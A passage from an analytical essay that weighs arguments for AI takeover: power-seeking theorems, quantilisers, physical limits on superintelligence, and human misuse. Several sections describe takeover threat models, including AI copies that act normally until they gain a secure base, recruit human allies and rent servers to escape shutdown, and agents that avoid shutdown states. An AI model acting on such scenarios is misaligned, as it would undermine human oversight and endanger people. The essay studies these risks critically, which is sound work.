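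Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by how well an agent could do on average across those goals. If each ending has a random value between 0 and 1, an agent with only one possible ending averages 1/2. An agent that can choose the better of two endings averages 2/3, and one that can choose the best of three averages 3/4.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward also tends to avoid any state it can never leave. Researchers often model shutdown as such a state, so optimal agents in these models tend to avoid it.

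Even here, the move that gives the most power isn't always the best one. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one move gives more power than another (3/4 compared with 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of random goals and is a longer route to the rest.

Turner and Tadepalli show that the tendency doesn't require optimality, which answers the objection that real systems are rarely optimal. It also appears in agents that choose at random, agents that only roughly favour better outcomes, and even agents that always choose the worst outcome by their own standards. An agent that reliably defeats its own goals is hardly ambitious, so the theorems rest on how many outcomes each option leaves open rather than on ambition.

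The decision-maker does need to be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could send it further. Better algorithms explore the whole level and are easier to redirect. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training methods will generally be more retargetable, so the tendency to seek power would grow with capability.

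Turner and colleagues' theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. Their Pac-Man example also has no other player to disempower.

### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents will pursue it. The argument for existential catastrophe depends on the strongest, that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad says that money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about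 other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every rival.

Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in one of which it might count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that, for most goals, the agent does best by going there.

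The Pac-Man example shows how easily this works. If the ghost can lead to ten different "game over" screens and each counts as a separate ending, there are ten endings on the left and two on the right, so five out of six orders favour dying. If this really worked, designers could easily make AI systems retire. A defender could reply that no sensible agent cares which screen appears. That seems right, but then the number of endings doesn't settle the question, and the argument also needs a view about which differences an agent will care about. More goals plausibly depend on what happens in the world than on which sheep an agent counts, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

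Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, and a shuffled version of those goals may never have been a realistic possibility. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a monster, but that doesn't mean he came close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more monstrous versions of him without making any of them more likely. Similarly, developers don't pick an AI system's goals by shuffling, so the proportion of shuffled goals that favour power is little evidence of what training will produce.

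This seems to me the most damaging of the objections.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage power-seeking. The dispute is therefore about how reliably training works.

Thorstad is optimistic about that. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what people want, but weaker evidence about what would guide a far more capable system, which could understand human morality without caring about it, like Carlsmith's banana-seeking agents.

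An older model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, comes closer to the idea of total optimisation. As Thorstad (2024) describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the model divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them to maximise its total score. The agent will drain any region it is indifferent to, just as the machine in the proxy example drained *b*. But if it cares about every region, the result depends on how much it cares about each. Thorstad argues that this adds little to the familiar point that agents make trade-offs.

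### What remains of instrumental convergence

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices she would be more likely to make than by chance alone. He finds that Sia is biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving her present desires and choosing acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

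Part of the explanation is that useful things aren't always worth pursuing. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. Some people reply that gaining power would have very little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about Sia's desires.

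His model also has a weakness, because it treats how much Sia likes one possible world as unrelated to how much she likes any other, however similar they are. Real goals have more structure. An agent that wants many paperclips will usually want still more, and steel is useful in nearly all the worlds it likes. By assuming random desires, the model may therefore understate how useful resources are for the goals that AI systems could actually have.

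Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. Tarsney proves that there is a real sense in which power is useful for most goals, but also that no such notion of power can rank every pair of options. For example, whether a person gains more power by inheriting a fortune or by becoming the editor of a national newspaper depends on what they want to do, so knowing that they seek power doesn't tell you which they will choose.

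The prediction becomes stronger when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. On a scale where the agent's worst possible outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1, a bid for absolute power is worth at least 0.9 if it has a 90 per cent chance of working and success would let the agent bring about its best outcome. The agent has reason to decline only if it can expect at least that much some other way. The system guarding the cup had such an alternative, since it could expect 0.99 by doing nothing.

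But success might not let the agent bring about its best outcome. If it most wants humans to remain in charge, it can't get that by overthrowing them. So even near-absolute power appeals only to agents that don't care much how they get it.

The theorems therefore support the claim that an agent would probably have reason to take over if it optimises well, has goals unrelated to human control and could take over at little risk. They do not establish whether training produces such goals, whether trained systems pursue any goal as consistently as such an agent would, or whether a takeover would ever be worth the risk.

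### Optimising less hard

If nobody can write a perfect objective, designers could limit how hard a system pursues an imperfect one. The limit has to apply to how the system chooses actions, because capping the goal isn't enough, as the cup example showed.

| Type of system | How it chooses | What it might do about the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Takes the action with the highest expected score | Seizes the building to get from 99 to 99.9 per cent |
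| Satisficer | Takes any action that scores above a threshold | Does nothing, or seizes the building |
| Quantiliser | Picks at random from the best fraction *q* of ordinary actions | Puts up a sign or locks the door |

A satisficer with a threshold of 95 per cent does not need to seize the building, but it could still do so, because that action also meets the threshold. Its safety depends on how it chooses among the actions that are good enough.

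A quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as what a human caretaker might do. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the best fraction *q* and picks one at random, weighted by how common each was in the original distribution. Turner and Tadepalli credit the idea to a 2016 paper by Jessica Taylor.

This gives a guarantee about harm. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of action *x* in ordinary behaviour, and let *h*(*x*) be the harm it does, which is never negative. The baseline harm is the sum of *P*(*x*) × *h*(*x*) over all actions. A quantiliser drops the actions outside the best fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by *q* so that they add up to 1. Therefore

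expected harm = (1/*q*) × (sum of *P*(*x*) × *h*(*x*) over the best fraction) ≤ (1/*q*) × (baseline harm).

The inequality holds because putting the dropped actions back can only add harm. With *q* = 0.01, expected harm is at most 100 times the baseline. If a caretaker would seize the local power station once in a billion cases, the quantiliser does so at most once in ten million.

Designers can use the bound without knowing what the harms are, because it covers every attribute they forgot to put in the objective, as long as ordinary behaviour rarely damages it. But the method limits performance. At *q* = 0.01 the system does about as well as a typical result from the best 1 per cent of ordinary attempts, which is useful but won't produce a plan that no human would ever think of. Making *q* smaller improves the score but weakens the guarantee.

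The bound also applies only to a single choice. If a disaster requires two particular actions in a row and the system quantilises each one separately, the factor can reach 100 × 100, or 10,000. Choosing a whole plan at once limits the factor to 100, but designers then need a trustworthy distribution of whole plans.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that satisficers and quantilisers also tend to prefer the larger set of outcomes. This doesn't contradict the bound, because a quantiliser's safety depends on the behaviour it starts from. Their quantiliser starts from a uniform distribution over outcomes, so in the Pac-Man example its ordinary behaviour already favours staying alive.

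Marklund and colleagues reach a related result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They reward a system for a higher proxy score and penalise it for straying from a safe starting policy. They prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy and some strength of optimisation will beat the starting policy, however little information the designer conveys. Developers often do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during later training. But they can't learn where to stop from the theorem or from a rising proxy score. In the earlier example, *a* was still rising when true value began to fall.

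### Why the limits may not last

Suppose a quantiliser's ordinary actions include writing software. One good way to achieve almost any objective is to build a second system that pursues it without limits. Engineers build optimisers all the time, so this action is much more common than seizing a power station. If they would build a dangerous one in 1 of 1,000 cases, the bound at *q* = 0.01 allows the quantiliser to do so in up to 1 of 10. The bound still holds, but the baseline is no longer safe because it includes building dangerous optimisers. A satisficer has the same problem, since a maximiser built to do its job would easily pass its threshold. Designers could forbid either system from building successors, but they would need a definition that covers helping others to build one and still permits useful programming.

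Competition could weaken the limits even if no system builds anything. A firm that sets *q* at 0.01 may lose customers to one that sets it at 0.0001, where the bound on harm is 10,000 times the baseline. Firms that optimise harder would grow at the expense of more careful ones. This competition is itself an optimisation process, with profit as the proxy, and can run without anyone directing it.

Optimising harder doesn't always give a firm an advantage, though. If a firm neglects an attribute customers notice, such as whether the product keeps working, they will leave and the firm will have a reason to optimise less aggressively. The pressure to keep optimising is worse when the harm falls on people who aren't customers, or appears only after the sale.

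## The case that intelligence cannot remove physical limits

A system has to carry out its plans in the physical world, however hard it optimises. Bacteria take hours or days to grow and a chip plant takes years to build, and thinking harder does little to speed up either. Some critics of the total-optimisation scenario conclude that even a vastly intelligent AI would gain power slowly and unreliably, and would depend for a long time on people and equipment it did not control.

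George Hosu, the blogger who thought the dispute over agency was really about the limits of intelligence, imagines physicists who need niobium for their next experiment. Even if a perfect intelligence analysed all their data, they would still have to wait four days for the metal to arrive from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If the experiment showed nothing useful, they would have to wait until the next month for the money to buy more. Hosu suspects that removing every delay due to thinking would speed up science somewhat but wouldn't cause an explosion of discoveries.

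Hosu's historical evidence is that hundreds of times more scientists work now than in the early twentieth century, yet physics has slowed down, and most recent progress has needed large and expensive experiments. This gives the view some support, but the early physicists may have found the easier results first. Hiring more people of similar ability is also a poor test of what a much better mind would do. Hosu holds the view with very little confidence and thinks nobody could run the experiments needed to settle it.

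In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. They argue that human power comes from tools, not from raw intelligence. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago, but their tools let them fly and split atoms.

A later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, describes a long series of steps between a new capability and its effects on society. Developers first have to turn a model into a useful product. Users then have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws have to adapt, which may take longest. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

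Many of these obstacles lie outside the AI system, so Narayanan and Kapoor think a system couldn't remove them by improving its own design. They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly, so a new record on a capability test isn't evidence against their view. They also say that many of the limits *should* be external. Their view is therefore partly a recommendation, because a firm can remove some of the limits by giving an AI system control of the firm's bank account and the right to sign contracts.

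### Where extra intelligence stops helping

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants people to ask how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. He is applying to intelligence what economists call marginal returns, which is how much one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. His example is an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little by hiring more pilots.

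Amodei considers "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He thinks its effect would vary by task, and rejects both the view that it would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes an even more capable system, a superintelligence that would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem. The report still calls it "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Its list of limits overlaps with Amodei's, and five of these matter most for a takeover: slow experiments, missing data, chaotic systems, computational hardness, and dependence on materials, machines and human cooperation.

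The most familiar physical limit is the time that experiments take. Cells take time to divide and animals take time to age, so animal studies can take months and human trials can take years. A good enough simulation could sometimes replace an experiment, but nobody can simulate a whole organism or an economy precisely enough. Scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, so the delays add up.

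Missing data is a different problem, because it can remain however long people wait. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them. Probability theory shows why thinking harder may not help. For two theories *A* and *B*,

P(*A* given the data) / P(*B* given the data) = [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] × [P(data given *A*) / P(data given *B*)].

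If both theories predict the existing data equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the data don't change the odds. A superintelligence could perhaps show that one theory is simpler, or notice a prediction everyone had missed. Otherwise it would need a new accelerator, though Amodei thinks a superintelligence might help build one sooner.

### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out the consequences for a ball bouncing between three round discs on an idealised table with no friction or slope. Each disc has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gap *L* between discs is at least 5 centimetres.

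Suppose the ball is a tiny distance *d* to one side of where the player thinks it is. It will hit the disc at a slightly different point, where the curved surface faces in a slightly different direction. The difference in direction is at least *d*/*R*, measured in radians, and the reflection doubles it. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disc, the error has grown to at least

*L* × 2*d*/*R* = 5 × 2*d*/2 = 5*d*.

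Each further bounce multiplies the error by at least five again. If the player starts with an error the size of an atom, it grows like this:

| Bounces | The error is at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 12 | 24 mm |

After 12 bounces the error is larger than the radius of a disc, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the disc. Measuring the position 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about four bounces, because four bounces multiply the error by 625. Heninger treats the width of an atom as the best precision anyone could achieve, partly because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. That principle would allow much finer precision for something as heavy as a pinball, but even an initial error a million times smaller would add fewer than nine bounces to the forecast.

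AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that some important facts about the future are unknowable at any level of intelligence. This seems right, but it bears more on what a superintelligence could foresee than on what it could do. Heninger notes, for example, that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball with a flipper and aiming for a ramp that scores well and brings the ball back.

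In a discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one critic of Heninger objects that the calculation doesn't show any ceiling on skill at the game. Another, commenting on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, expects a capable planner to choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* also objects that the argument would apply equally to humans, who nevertheless carry out plans in a chaotic world all the time.

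These replies work best for a planner that can watch events and correct its course. A player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would need to predict only one bounce ahead. To make such corrections, an AI system would need sensors, machines or helpers in the right places. Frequent corrections also give people more chances to notice a secret plan. Chaos is therefore a more serious obstacle to a takeover that has to run without adjustments.

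### Computational hardness

Some problems have simple rules and no missing information, but too many possibilities to check. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking one move further ahead by brute force takes about 35 times as much work. A computer 1,000 times faster could search less than two moves further in the same time. Genewein and colleagues conclude that even a superintelligence couldn't play provably perfect chess.

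This hardly matters in practice. Chess engines, for example, ignore most possible moves and still beat every human. Results about computational hardness usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while most practical plans only need a good enough answer. Encryption is an important exception, because a nearly correct key does not decrypt the message. But nobody has proved that the problems behind today's encryption methods are as hard as their designers hope.

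Some presumed limits may also turn out not to exist. The exponential time hypothesis, which many results in computer science assume, roughly states that certain logic problems take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of it. They add that researchers know much less about which problems lack good approximate solutions, and that the only way to find out may be to look for such solutions and test them. Computational hardness is therefore a real limit, but it does little to help predict what a superintelligence could not do.

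### Materials, machines and people

An AI system that has designed a better chip still needs someone to mine the materials, build the plant and supply the electricity, and it may also need permission. Amodei lists nuclear power and supersonic flight among the technologies held back by regulation or misplaced fears, and clinical trials delay new drugs even when the chemistry is finished.

Hosu argues that people who already have power also limit what intelligence can achieve. A king may choose the cleverest of his ten sons as his heir, while a million of his 100 million subjects may be cleverer but are not candidates. An AI that trades 20 per cent better than anyone on Wall Street may still lose out to a bank that has inside information, influence over regulators and billions of dollars to trade with.

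Hosu also suspects that computers may never understand people as efficiently as other people do, because one human brain is a very good model of another. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The human limits are less reassuring about catastrophe than the physical ones. Amodei's list assumes an aligned AI that obeys the law and avoids harming people. A hostile system would not restrain itself in this way, and it could develop a poison without the clinical trials that a medicine needs. But a system that breaks the law has to hide, so it loses the suppliers, landlords and employees who would have worked with it openly.

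### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a process. Let *w* be the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for the world, and let *k* be the factor by which the thinking becomes faster. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*).

In a ten-year project with nine years of thinking and one year of waiting, *w* is 0.1. If an AI system thinks 1,000 times faster than the people it replaces, the nine years shrink to just over three days, but the year of waiting remains. The overall speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. With infinitely fast thinking, it would be exactly 10.

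| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

The law is a good argument against inferring that thinking 1,000 times faster means inventing things 1,000 times faster. It is much less reassuring as a limit on danger, because even a tenfold speed-up would fit a century of research into ten years, and few institutions could keep up with that.

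A lot depends on how much research time is spent waiting, which nobody knows for most fields. Amodei argues that this share is small for the discoveries that matter most in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. One example is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The main shortage during that time seems to have been of people with the right idea. Amodei thinks that with many more talented researchers, the rate of such discoveries could rise at least tenfold.

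The CRISPR example benefits from hindsight, however. In the 1980s, CRISPR was one of many curious facts about bacteria, and researchers would have had to test a large number of them to learn which were useful.

### Could AI improve itself past the limits?

People who expect an intelligence explosion might reply that an AI could make itself far more intelligent and then find ways around the obstacles. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that the growth would last long enough. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches 1,000 times its original level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth usually levels off. A famous 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but with that year nearly over, the population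 is a little more than 8 billion.

One reason growth may slow is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the chip industry kept doubling transistor numbers at a regular pace only by adding more money and people, as the productivity of its research fell by a factor of 18.

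Genewein and colleagues use the same figure to argue the opposite. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes many years, but a company could start 18 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours by taking computers off other work. They also estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, 18 times as many copies would cost the same as the original number after about 15 months. But this applies only to the thinking, and the copies would still have to wait for their experiments, including the increasingly large ones that AI research requires.

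Thorstad's reasons also include bottlenecks. Amdahl's law applies here to the AI system's own software and hardware. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, the whole algorithm can run at most ten times faster. Better hardware also needs new mines, plants and power stations. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced only a linear rise in Elo ratings, which measure playing strength.

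The Elo evidence is weaker than Thorstad suggests, because the scale is logarithmic. A player who is 400 points ahead has odds of about 10 to 1, and a player who is 800 points ahead has odds of about 100 to 1. Each equal gain in rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so growth that looks disappointing on a graph can still give one side a very large advantage.

Thorstad makes a good case against assuming that intelligence will grow without limit, but not for assuming that it will stop near the human level. Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau there unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems working together. They list seven possible sources of friction, including a shortage of training data, the cost of energy and chips, and the difficulty of grading work that no human can match. They describe ways around each one, such as training on AI-generated data, and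 leave open how much each friction matters.

### Better minds need fewer experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the logic of Amdahl's law. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another part of their book's online supplement, describes a three-hour shopping trip with two hours on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times faster overall.

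They deny, however, that the waiting time is fixed. A better mind might get the answer from old data, find a quicker test, or run many rough tests at once instead of one careful test. It might also build a device that works whichever theory is true. Engineers did this with the first GPS satellites, which they programmed with two clocks, one using Einstein's theory and one not.

In the ten-year project, halving the wait raises the overall speed-up from 9.9 to 1/(0.05 + 0.0009), or about 19.6. Cutting the wait to a tenth raises the speed-up to about 92. If the wait stays the same, making the thinking another 1,000 times faster adds less than 1 per cent to the speed-up. A fast thinker would therefore have a strong reason to shorten the wait.

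Independent experiments are easy to run at the same time, but if each result determines what to try next, running them together means preparing for every possible sequence of results. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, each taking a month and giving a yes or a no. Running every possible experiment at once would take one month instead of ten, but it would require 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 experiments, about 100 times as many. Hosu's physicists would therefore need much more niobium. This approach also wouldn't work if one experiment produced the material for the next.

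Yudkowsky and Soares's historical examples support a modest version of their reply. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with improved methods. This shows that people can remove a bottleneck once they work on it, but the project still took 13 years. Einstein's theory of general relativity explained an oddity in the orbit of Mercury before astronomers confirmed its prediction about starlight during the eclipse of 1919. But astronomers had spent decades collecting the observations of Mercury, and for most open questions, nobody has yet collected the decisive data.

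Similarly, Genewein and colleagues think a present-day type of model trained only on what people knew before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, however much of that text it had. Some of Yudkowsky and Soares's more ambitious ideas also depend on experiments that nobody has done. For example, they suggest creating a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that an AI could direct laboratory work without slow human assistants, but developing the bacterium would presumably require those assistants at first.

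Both sides agree that the physical world imposes some delay, but they disagree about how much of it a much more intelligent mind could avoid. No general argument can settle that, because the answer will be very different for software than for vaccines.

### An advantage is enough

Physical limits apply to everyone, but MIRI's comparison of transistors with neurons suggests that they are well above human ability. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that capabilities can hit bottlenecks and plateaus, and that more intelligence doesn't always bring more power. But they see no reason why the plateau should be at our level. Human intelligence has many flaws, yet it put people on the moon and made us far more capable than chimpanzees.

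A takeover also doesn't require perfection. A chess engine can't calculate every line, but it only needs to calculate better than its opponent. Similarly, an AI system wouldn't have to predict next month's weather or break the laws of thermodynamics to defeat humans, since humans can't do those things either.

But in chess both players start with the same pieces. An engine that started with only its king and pawns would lose to any competent club player, because skill can make up for only so much missing material. Humans begin with the armies, the factories and the power stations. Anyone who applies the chess example to a takeover has to explain how the AI would acquire resources like these.

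### Strength in numbers

In 2012, Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute for neglecting tool AI. Ten years later, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog Cold Takes, he offered an explanation that doesn't depend on superintelligence. He assumes an AI that can do whatever a human can do from a computer, and asks how many copies its developer could run.

Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. If training uses *T* operations and running one copy for a year uses *r*, the computers that trained the model could run *T*/*r* copies for a year each. Karnofsky uses estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra to put the number of copies at several hundred million. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

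The number is a forecast about a future system, so it could be wrong by a large factor. But a different calculation, based on Amodei's picture, gives a similar result. Even one million copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person, would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people.

Such a population wouldn't need to invent exotic weapons, because it could earn money, hack into computers and recruit people, much as in Carlsmith's account. Karnofsky adds that these human allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names, giving the AI systems somewhere safe from shutdown. By then people might also have put AI in charge of many robots and military drones. All of this would take time, but it would use existing machines and institutions and so avoid most of the slow experiments.

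Karnofsky's argument is weakest at the beginning. He concedes that being "virtual" would make things harder for the AIs, because humans could attack or switch off the places where most of the servers are. The AIs would have to act normally until they had a secure base. To ask what would happen next, he also assumes that the copies want to overthrow humanity and work together to do it. If many of the copies stayed loyal, humans would have millions of capable allies too. The argument shows that the AIs' lack of superhuman genius wouldn't be enough to protect us, but not that the copies would turn against us.

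### Which takeover arguments survive

Physical limits are a serious problem for any scenario in which an AI goes from its first idea to control of the world within days, using technology it must invent along the way. New technology needs materials and tests, and some of the tests will fail. Genewein and colleagues say nobody can be certain that a superintelligence could reshape matter at will with tiny robots or "cure" ageing, but they are equally clear that the known limits don't show these things to be impossible. A scenario that relies on such a technology therefore needs more evidence for it than the AI's intelligence alone.

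The limits also weaken scenarios in which the AI is sure to win. The system guarding the cup had a reason to attack only if its chance of success was above 98 per cent. Unpredictable events, unreliable helpers and untested machines make that confidence harder to reach. But a system that expected people to shut it down or retrain it anyway would have less to lose and might accept much worse odds.

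The argument from physical limits barely weakens the scenario of a slower takeover with existing technology. Carlsmith's version does not assume a sudden leap in capability, and in Karnofsky's, the AI copies could spend years becoming useful to the economy before they did anything hostile. During those years, people would probably remove many of the external limits themselves by giving AI systems money, machines and authority because it was profitable.

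Human defenders also have to wait for factories and test results, and often for elections and court cases. A system that thinks 100 times faster than a person can make more use of such delays, since a one-day wait for a delivery gives it more than three months' worth of thinking to prepare the next step. Amodei accepts nearly all of these limits. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on the dangers of powerful AI, repeats that the response time of the physical world may hold such a system back, but still treats it as a grave threat.

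## The case that people can supply the harmful goal

Hosu argues that if intelligence did give a large advantage over the material world, the AI's own goals would hardly matter. Asking whether it "wants" to destroy humanity would be like asking whether an atomic bomb wants to destroy a city. Anyone directing a sufficiently capable system would have the same advantage, and people who want to kill as many others as they can would gladly use it. Hosu's examples are cults that tried to build nuclear weapons or attacked civilians with germs, and school shooters who don't care whether they survive.

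Hosu argues against combining the belief that AI could become powerful enough to overwhelm humanity with the belief that we would be safe as long as it had no goals of its own. Someone who holds the first belief needs a further reason for the second. Hosu doubts the first belief himself, so he isn't predicting that terrorists will end the world.

People who gave a powerful AI a harmful goal might still fail, because the people defending themselves would have powerful AI too, or because governments might keep it away from anyone dangerous. Agency would make it harder to restrict access, because a company can control who uses a tool, but an agent might act without anyone's permission.

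### Power without a rogue AI

The scientist Michael Nielsen takes the condition much more seriously than Hosu does. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it confers, whether humans or machines use that power. He doesn't deny that an AI could go rogue, but he thinks the focus on this possibility leads people who find it implausible to dismiss the whole danger. It also leads those who take it seriously to work on alignment, which makes powerful AI easier to sell and so speeds up its arrival. In an earlier essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen points out that a perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage if it were controlled by someone like Vladimir Putin or a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

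Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult founded in 1987, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including some trained scientists. After failing to win political power in 1990, its leaders went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. Nielsen cites the historian Charles Townshend, who writes that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. This is good evidence that some organised and educated people want mass death, but also that a group can have the poison and still be far from achieving it. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the competence Aum lacked.

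Carlsmith's argument needs an AI that can plan and understands power, but a person could supply both. An intelligence agency might have a system that is very good at hacking, persuasion and analysis but never acts on its own. Its officers would choose which governments to infiltrate, when to hide and what to do if somebody notices. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, worked roughly this way on a small scale. It had no goals, and people spent years planning the attack. If this division of labour is enough for a catastrophe, one could happen before AI systems have much agency.

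Stuxnet also took the resources of a state, and it only damaged some centrifuges. An officer who has to approve every step slows the system to human speed. Anyone in a hurry would be tempted to let the system make the plans as well, so misuse of a tool could easily become misuse of an agent.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

How much one person could destroy depends partly on facts about nature that nobody has discovered yet. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

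An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which it took only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but the secret would have leaked sooner or later, and nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities. Bostrom concludes that we were lucky nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

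According to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably solve global problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global economic output of more than half, lasting over a decade, which is a threshold well short of existential catastrophe.

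A technology can be fairly hard to use and still be a black ball if it does enough damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If such a group could instead spend the year making a germ that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen thinks humanity will probably discover what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way for a small group to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today, but mirror bacteria are a candidate. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of ordinary molecules, and immune systems might not recognise them. Several scientists who had been working towards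 creating them published a warning and gave up the work. AI could help people find a recipe sooner and help more of them follow it, though it is not part of the hypothesis.

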